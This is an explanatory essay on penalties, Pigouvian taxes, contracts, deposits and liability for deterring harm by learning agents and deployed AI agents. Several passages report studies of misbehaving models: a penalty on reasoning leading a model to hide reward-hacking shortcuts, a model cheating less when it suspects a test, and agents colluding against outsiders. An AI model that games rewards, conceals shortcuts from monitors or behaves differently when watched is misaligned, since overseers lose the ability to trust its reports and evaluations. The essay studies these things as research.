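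### Attackers that can afford the fine

A fine that stops the average attacker may not stop the most successful one. An agent that gathers apples quickly, or can defend a whole patch, gains more than others do by removing a rival. If that gain is 20 instead of 6, attacking a peaceful rival remains worthwhile until the fine averages 25, so a fine of 12 would stop the other agents but not this one. A designer therefore needs to base the fine on the largest gain any agent can make by removing a rival, or reduce that gain.

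The same problem arises when the stakes rise during training, because any fixed penalty fails once the reward is large enough. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule, with a fixed weight for each. A logistic function converts the difference between the two weighted values into the probability that the agent breaks the rule. If the rule's weighted value is 11 and the task's is 5, the agent breaks the rule about once in 400 decisions. If the task's value rises to 11, the agent breaks the rule half the time, and if it rises to 16, 99% of the time.

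A designer can forbid a harmful action outright instead of putting a cost on it, so that the action stays unavailable however large the reward. Brennan and colleagues think prohibitions make sense where one violation could be disastrous, but that agents can't learn from experience to correct a mistaken prohibition. For example, removing the beam from a foraging game would also leave agents unable to punish overharvesting.

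### Harm that moves out of sight

A penalty covers only the behavior it describes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests a method that detects unwanted habits in a language model's replies during training and adds a penalty for each one. Some habits became much rarer, but the most common ones never disappeared. One habit kept becoming more common until a penalty explicitly covered it.

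That pattern grew in the same way when there were no penalties, so the other penalties probably didn't cause its growth. Displacement in the strict sense means that penalizing one harmful act makes another more common. In a game like Gathering, a fine for tagging might lead agents to block a rival's path or strip its patch of apples. To detect this, a designer would have to compare how much food the victims collect with and without the fine, instead of only counting hits.

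Penalizing a visible sign of misconduct can also make the misconduct harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case from Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

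Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If these signs track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its written reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

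Agents that learn to hide their attacks lower q, the probability that an attack is detected. With a fine of 30, an attacker loses 15 on average per attack if the environment detects half of all attacks, but only 3 if agents learn to hide four fifths of those it used to catch. The fine that stopped attacks at first is then far too small, yet the designer sees fewer attacks than before. A penalty based on the harm itself, such as the food a victim loses, is harder to avoid by hiding the attack.

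### Does restraint outlast the penalty?

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) tested this in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. Pairs of learning agents played one of three games for 4,000 episodes while a planning program gave them extra rewards and punishments to encourage cooperation. The researchers then turned the planner off, and the agents played another 4,000 episodes. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

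| Game | Reason to defect | Never any planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Greed and fear | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | Greed | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | Fear | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because an agent whose partner cooperates does best to cooperate too. It disappeared almost completely in the prisoner's dilemma, where that agent does better to defect. Chicken has the same structure as the hawk-dove game when injury costs more than the prize is worth. Cooperation in chicken averaged 53.8%, but it varied widely between runs and might have fallen further with more episodes.

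When attacking costs between 11 and 18, the extended hawk-dove game resembles the stag hunt, because fear is the only reason to attack. If recoil already costs an attacker 12, a temporary fine averaging more than 6 could end a war by bringing the total above 18, and peace should continue after the designer removes the fine. If recoil costs only 5, attacks should return once the fine is removed. A designer who wants to withdraw a fine therefore has to change the rules so that peace is stable without it.

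Keeping the penalty may be easier, because it is seldom applied once agents rarely do what it punishes. In Baumann and colleagues' experiments, the planner had to hand out less and less punishment as defection became rare.

Blocking harmful actions during training doesn't ensure that agents learn to avoid them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) used a filter that corrected unsafe actions before they took effect, and only 0.22% of training steps broke the safety limits. When the researchers removed the filter for testing, all the agents broke the limits, including those that had been penalized for every correction. An agent trained with such a filter doesn't experience most of the harm it would otherwise cause.

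Restraint can also fade during later training that rewards only the task. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent counts how often its environment has rewarded it for following the rule and for breaking it, and acts in those proportions. If we ignore the agent's starting assumptions, an agent with 100 rewards for following the rule will break it a tenth of the time after about 11 rewards for breaking it, and half the time after 100. With 1,000 rewards for following the rule, it takes about 111 and 1,000.

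In some experiments, small neural networks lost almost all their restraint after training on the task alone, with violations rising from under 0.7% to 99.9%. Violations stayed near zero when the networks also kept training on all their earlier experience. A designer who moves agents to a new game without an attack penalty could therefore keep training them on episodes from the old game as well.

Some models may also hold back only where they expect to be caught. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of trials, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one environment,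 but they suggest that testing whether an agent stays restrained without a penalty can be misleading if the agent can tell it is being tested.

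## Taxes, contracts and deposits

To set a fixed fine, a designer has to estimate the most any attacker could gain. The environment can instead compute the penalty for each attack from the damage it does. Agents can also agree on a penalty before they play, or put up a deposit they lose if they cause harm.

### A tax equal to the damage

An externality is an effect on others that doesn't count toward the responsible party's own payoff. In an attack, the damage to the victim, d, is an externality. A Pigouvian tax charges the responsible party for such damage, as a carbon tax charges emitters for the harm their emissions cause.

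Suppose an attacker gains 6 points by removing a rival, and the rival loses 20. A self-interested agent attacks if there is no tax. A tax of 20 turns the attacker's gain into a loss of 14, which equals the two agents' combined loss before the tax (6 − 20 = −14). The agent still maximizes only its own reward, but the tax reduces that reward by whatever others lose.

The table compares this tax with a fixed fine of 11.

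| Attacker's gain | Victim's damage | Combined effect on both | Attacker's result with the tax | Attacker's result with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | −14 | −14 | −5 |
| 15 | 20 | −5 | −5 | +4 |
| 6 | 4 | +2 | +2 | −5 |

The fine does not stop the attack in the second row. It also prevents the act in the third row, which does more good than harm. An example of such an act is pushing past a slow rival to reach food that is about to spoil. Like a fine, the tax has to be larger if some attacks go undetected.

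In the extended hawk-dove game, the tax prevents a war more reliably than it ends one. With the earlier values (V = 10, g = 6, C = d = 20), an agent gains 11 points more by attacking a dove than by leaving it alone. The dove loses 25, made up of 20 points of damage and its 5-point share of the prize. A tax of 25 therefore keeps a peaceful population peaceful. Against a hawk, however, an agent does 18 points better by fighting than by yielding. The hawk also loses 18, because it gets −2 instead of the 16 it would have got if its rival had yielded. The tax therefore exactly cancels the benefit of fighting and leaves the agent indifferent. To end the war, the designer would have to charge slightly more than the other side's loss or make yielding safer.

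### Measuring the damage

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a "tax planner" to find suitable taxes by trial and error. The planner observes the whole game and every agent's action. At each step, it sets a tax rate for each agent and decides how to share out the revenue:

new reward = own reward − tax rate × own reward + share × total tax collected

The planner's own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, and it loses reward if the taxes and payments don't balance. In one test, an agent could earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if another agent gave up 1 point to pull a lever. Ordinary self-interested agents failed this test, while agents with the planner reached the best possible total. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, two agents harvested full-time and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned the river full-time and received large payments, and the other two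 did some harvesting and some cleaning.

Neither game involves attacks, and this form of tax would work poorly in Gathering because it takes a percentage of what an agent earns at each step, and an agent earns nothing for a hit. The planner would have to tax the apples that the attacker collected later.

Hua and colleagues define the externality as the fall in the group's total reward, so the attacker's gain offsets part of the damage. In the example above, this gives 14 instead of 20, and a tax of 14 would still deter the attack. But if an attack brings the attacker 6 points and reduces the victim's reward by 10, the total falls by only 4, and a tax of 4 would leave the attack profitable. The trained planner doesn't charge this amount directly, since it learns whatever rates raise the total. A designer who computes the tax by formula should count only the damage to others.

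In a simulation, the designer could measure that damage by running the game from the same point with and without the attack. No one can do this for an agent in the real world, so the measurement may be wrong. If the measured damage is 5 when the true damage is 20, an attack that gains the agent 6 points is still worthwhile for it.

The designer also has to decide which acts to tax as harmful, because ordinary competition causes losses too. When apples are scarce, every apple one agent picks is one its rival can't have, so a tax on all losses to others would take away the whole reward for picking apples. A business that lowers its prices likewise takes customers from its competitors.

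### Learning what to charge

In 2018, Baumann and colleagues built an early example of learned incentive design, in which a planner learns what payments to set while the agents in the game adapt to them. The planner's task is difficult because a payment does not raise the group's total reward at first and helps only by changing what the agents learn to do.

Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner look one learning step ahead. If θᵢ stands for the numbers that determine agent i's policy, the agent changes them by

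Δθᵢ = ηᵢ × ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Pᵢ)

where Vᵢ is its expected reward from the game, Pᵢ is its expected payment from the planner, and ηᵢ is the size of the step. The symbol ∇ᵢ means the direction of change in θᵢ that raises the sum fastest. The planner then adjusts its payments to increase the group's total reward after this step:

V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, …, θₙ + Δθₙ)

In a prisoner's dilemma, the planner first learned to reward cooperation. Once the agents usually cooperated, it switched to punishing defection, because incentives cost less when they apply to the rarer act.

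The planner in the main experiments had exact information about how the agents' policies affected their rewards. Other experiments used a planner that had to estimate these effects from play, and one whose payments had to add up to zero. The table shows how likely both agents were to cooperate at the end of training.

| Planner | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
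| Exact knowledge, payments add up to zero | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Estimates from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In Chicken, moving reward from one agent to the other was enough to produce cooperation, but the planner that relied on estimates achieved much less of it and gave out more than six times as much reward per round.

More recent methods solve the general problem, which has two levels:

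choose φ to minimize L(φ, σ*), where σ* is an equilibrium of the game G(φ)

Here φ sets the payments, and G(φ) is the game with those payments included. An equilibrium is a pattern of play in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. L is the quantity the designer wants to reduce, such as total harm plus the amount paid out.

In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) trained one neural network to propose payments for a range of games. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how the agents will respond. In one task, the designer sees only the outcome, not what each agent did.

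The second network predicted that the proposed payments would raise the designer's reward by 0.25 points on average and do no harm in 79% of games. When the researchers computed the equilibrium with an exact solver, the average gain was only 0.05 points, and the payments did no harm in 52% of games. With a looser definition of equilibrium, the gain fell less, from 0.33 to 0.20. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the first network may be exploiting errors in the second. A designer who trains penalties against a model of the agents therefore needs to test them on the agents themselves.

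*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei and Han, 2026) considers a leader that pays independent learners, and proves that its algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the payments bring no immediate improvement. A very different set of payments might still work better.

### Contracts signed before play

Agents can also set the penalty for harm themselves. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let agents sign a contract before play that transfers reward from one agent to another whenever certain acts occur. The environment enforces the contract.

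In their prisoner's dilemma example, an agent that defects transfers 1.5 points to the other. Suppose both agents get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. With the contract, the lone defector and its partner each end up with 1.5. Each agent then does better by cooperating, because it gets 2 instead of 1.5 if the other cooperates and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other defects.

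In the extended hawk-dove game, a payment from attacker to victim has the same thresholds as a fine (11 to prevent a war, 18 to end one). But when both agents attack, their payments cancel out, so a contract that sets the payment too low does less damage than a fine that is too low. At 17, for example, neither ends a war, but the payment leaves the agents' average at −2, while the fine lowers it to −19.

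The paper proves that contracts lead to the best total reward for the group under these conditions:

- Every agent can observe the full state of the game.
- One agent proposes the contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept.
- The range of possible contracts is rich enough.
- The agents play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game.

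The proposer can keep the whole gain from a contract, so it has a reason to choose the one with the highest total payoff. For example, suppose two agents get −2 each at war and 10 between them at peace. The other agent should accept any contract that leaves it slightly better off than −2, so the proposer can claim almost 12. A weaker agent, which would do worse in a war, should accept even less. Contracts can stop the fighting while strong agents still benefit from their ability to fight. The guarantee also fails if two agents can make proposals.

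In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues add that a richer range of contracts raises the group's reward even when agents see only part of the game. Agents did better as a group with contracts in experiments with simple one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. None of these games involves attacks, so the experiments don't show whether contracts would stop agents from tagging each other.

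Detailed contracts are also hard to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agent may have to specify terms for every combination of actions in every situation. In Gathering, two agents with eight actions each have 64 combinations at every step, and five agents would have 32,768. A contract that covers only one harmful act is much shorter, but it doesn't penalize other ways of doing harm.

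### Contracts between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts on six language models in four social dilemmas. Each model proposed a contract, the models voted, and the winning contract took effect if all players accepted it. The paper compared contracts to repeated play, access to a partner's past behavior, and a mediator that chooses actions for any player that delegates to it.

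In the table, 0% means the reward when everyone defects and 100% means the reward when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Past behavior of partners | 32% | Not tested |
| Past behavior, including that of partners' earlier partners | 23% | Not tested |
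| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every arrangement except the simpler version of past behavior can support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the large differences come from how the models used them. Contracts probably worked well because one good proposal was enough, and choosing an action was simple once the players had signed it.

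The gains were unequal, though. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, with large differences between games. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". They also warn that agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. A contract penalizes only harm that its signatories care about, so two agents could sign one that rewards them for attacking a third.

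### Exploiting the payments

Payments give agents a new way to exploit one another. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that could send each other rewards without a binding contract. One agent can pay another to do unpleasant work, such as pulling a lever, until the habit is well established, and then stop paying while the other keeps working.

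Chelărescu counts an agent as exploited if its total reward, including payments, is lower than it would have been had the agent ignored payments from the start. Letting agents reject payments prevented exploitation but usually ended cooperation too. A binding contract should prevent a payer from exploiting an agent by stopping payments, because the payer must keep paying while the contract lasts.

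Rewarding agents for restraint, such as by giving them 5 points whenever they refrain from attacking, also gives them a reason to appear dangerous. Deducting points from agents that attack avoids this problem. But if those points go to the victim, it has a reason to provoke attacks or exaggerate its losses. Giving the victim slightly less than it lost would remove the reason to provoke attacks, but not the reason to exaggerate.

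### Deposits and agents with nothing to lose

A company that runs an online marketplace can't retrain other companies' agents, but it can set conditions for entry, limit what agents do and exclude those that cause harm. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes subtracting a sanction from a deployed agent's payoff, which doesn't require knowing how the model works inside. But the agent may have nothing to subtract from, or too little. If an agent holds 4 points and gains 6 from an attack, it keeps the 6 even if the platform seizes the original 4.

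A deposit solves this because the agent's owner pays in advance and gets the money back if the agent does no harm. The deposit has to cover everything the agent could gain before the platform reacts. If each attack gains the agent 6 points and it can make 100 attacks before anyone notices, a deposit of 600 points only cancels the gain. A rate limit that allows five attacks in that time lowers the required deposit to 30 points. Fully compensating the victims of those five attacks, at 20 points each, would take a deposit of 100.

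Deposits for AI agents seem untested, so these figures only illustrate the logic. A large deposit would also exclude users with little money. An insurer could guarantee the deposit for them and would then have a reason to check how the agent behaves.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving every user the same initial amount of a virtual currency, mainly so that agents can bid fairly for shared resources. The grant would also give each agent something to lose, provided its owner couldn't get a second one under another name.

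### Reputation and identity

A good reputation can work like a deposit, because an agent that causes harm loses future business. Two papers propose using reputation this way but do not test it. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes reputation systems in which the lost business would outweigh the immediate gain from selfish or deceptive acts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining reputation with audits and human oversight in controlled markets for agents.

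*CoopEval* gives reason for caution about reputation, which was the least effective arrangement it compared. Bad behavior did have consequences, since models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought little benefit. The games lasted only five rounds on average, and reputation might matter more in a lasting market.

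Reputation also fails if an agent can return under a new name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues propose "identity binding", which would verify the identity of a person or company and link it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making that identity public. For example, an internet phone call from an agent could carry a tag identifying the person who controls the agent, which would help investigators trace scams.

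*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that legal remedies need a reliable path, with fair procedures, from a harmful act to a definite person or organization. Close monitoring is no substitute for this path because, the paper notes, one can watch an anonymous actor "in perfect detail and still have no defendant."

Without such a path, companies may refuse agents access. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorized. Blocking prevents harm but also shuts out harmless agents.

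### Liability and costs that no one notices

Once a victim can identify the person or company behind an agent, a court can order that person or company to pay damages. Damages based on the victim's loss work much like a Pigouvian tax, except that the victim receives the money. They deter too little if many victims never sue. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents as of April 2026. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds the authority a user gave it.

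Who should pay depends partly on who could have prevented the harm. A developer can retrain a model and so change every copy of it, while a user chooses an agent's task and what it can access. If only users are liable, the developer has less reason to fix a fault that does a little damage in thousands of places. If only developers are liable, users have less reason to supervise their agents.

Liability also reduces harm only if someone responds to the payments. Suppose a company's agent harms others ten times a month, gaining 6 points and paying 20 each time. The company loses 140 points a month, but it may not notice if its budget is much larger. A language model doesn't normally learn from these payments either, unless someone includes them in its prompt or training. If neither the company nor the model responds, the agent would keep doing harm even though the tax was set correctly.

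*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that agents might need extra approval for higher bids on a user's behalf. A platform could apply the same idea to penalties by reporting each one separately and suspending the agent until its owner approves further activity. The owner would then know about the harm, and the interruption would add an inconvenience that is harder to overlook than a line in a monthly bill.
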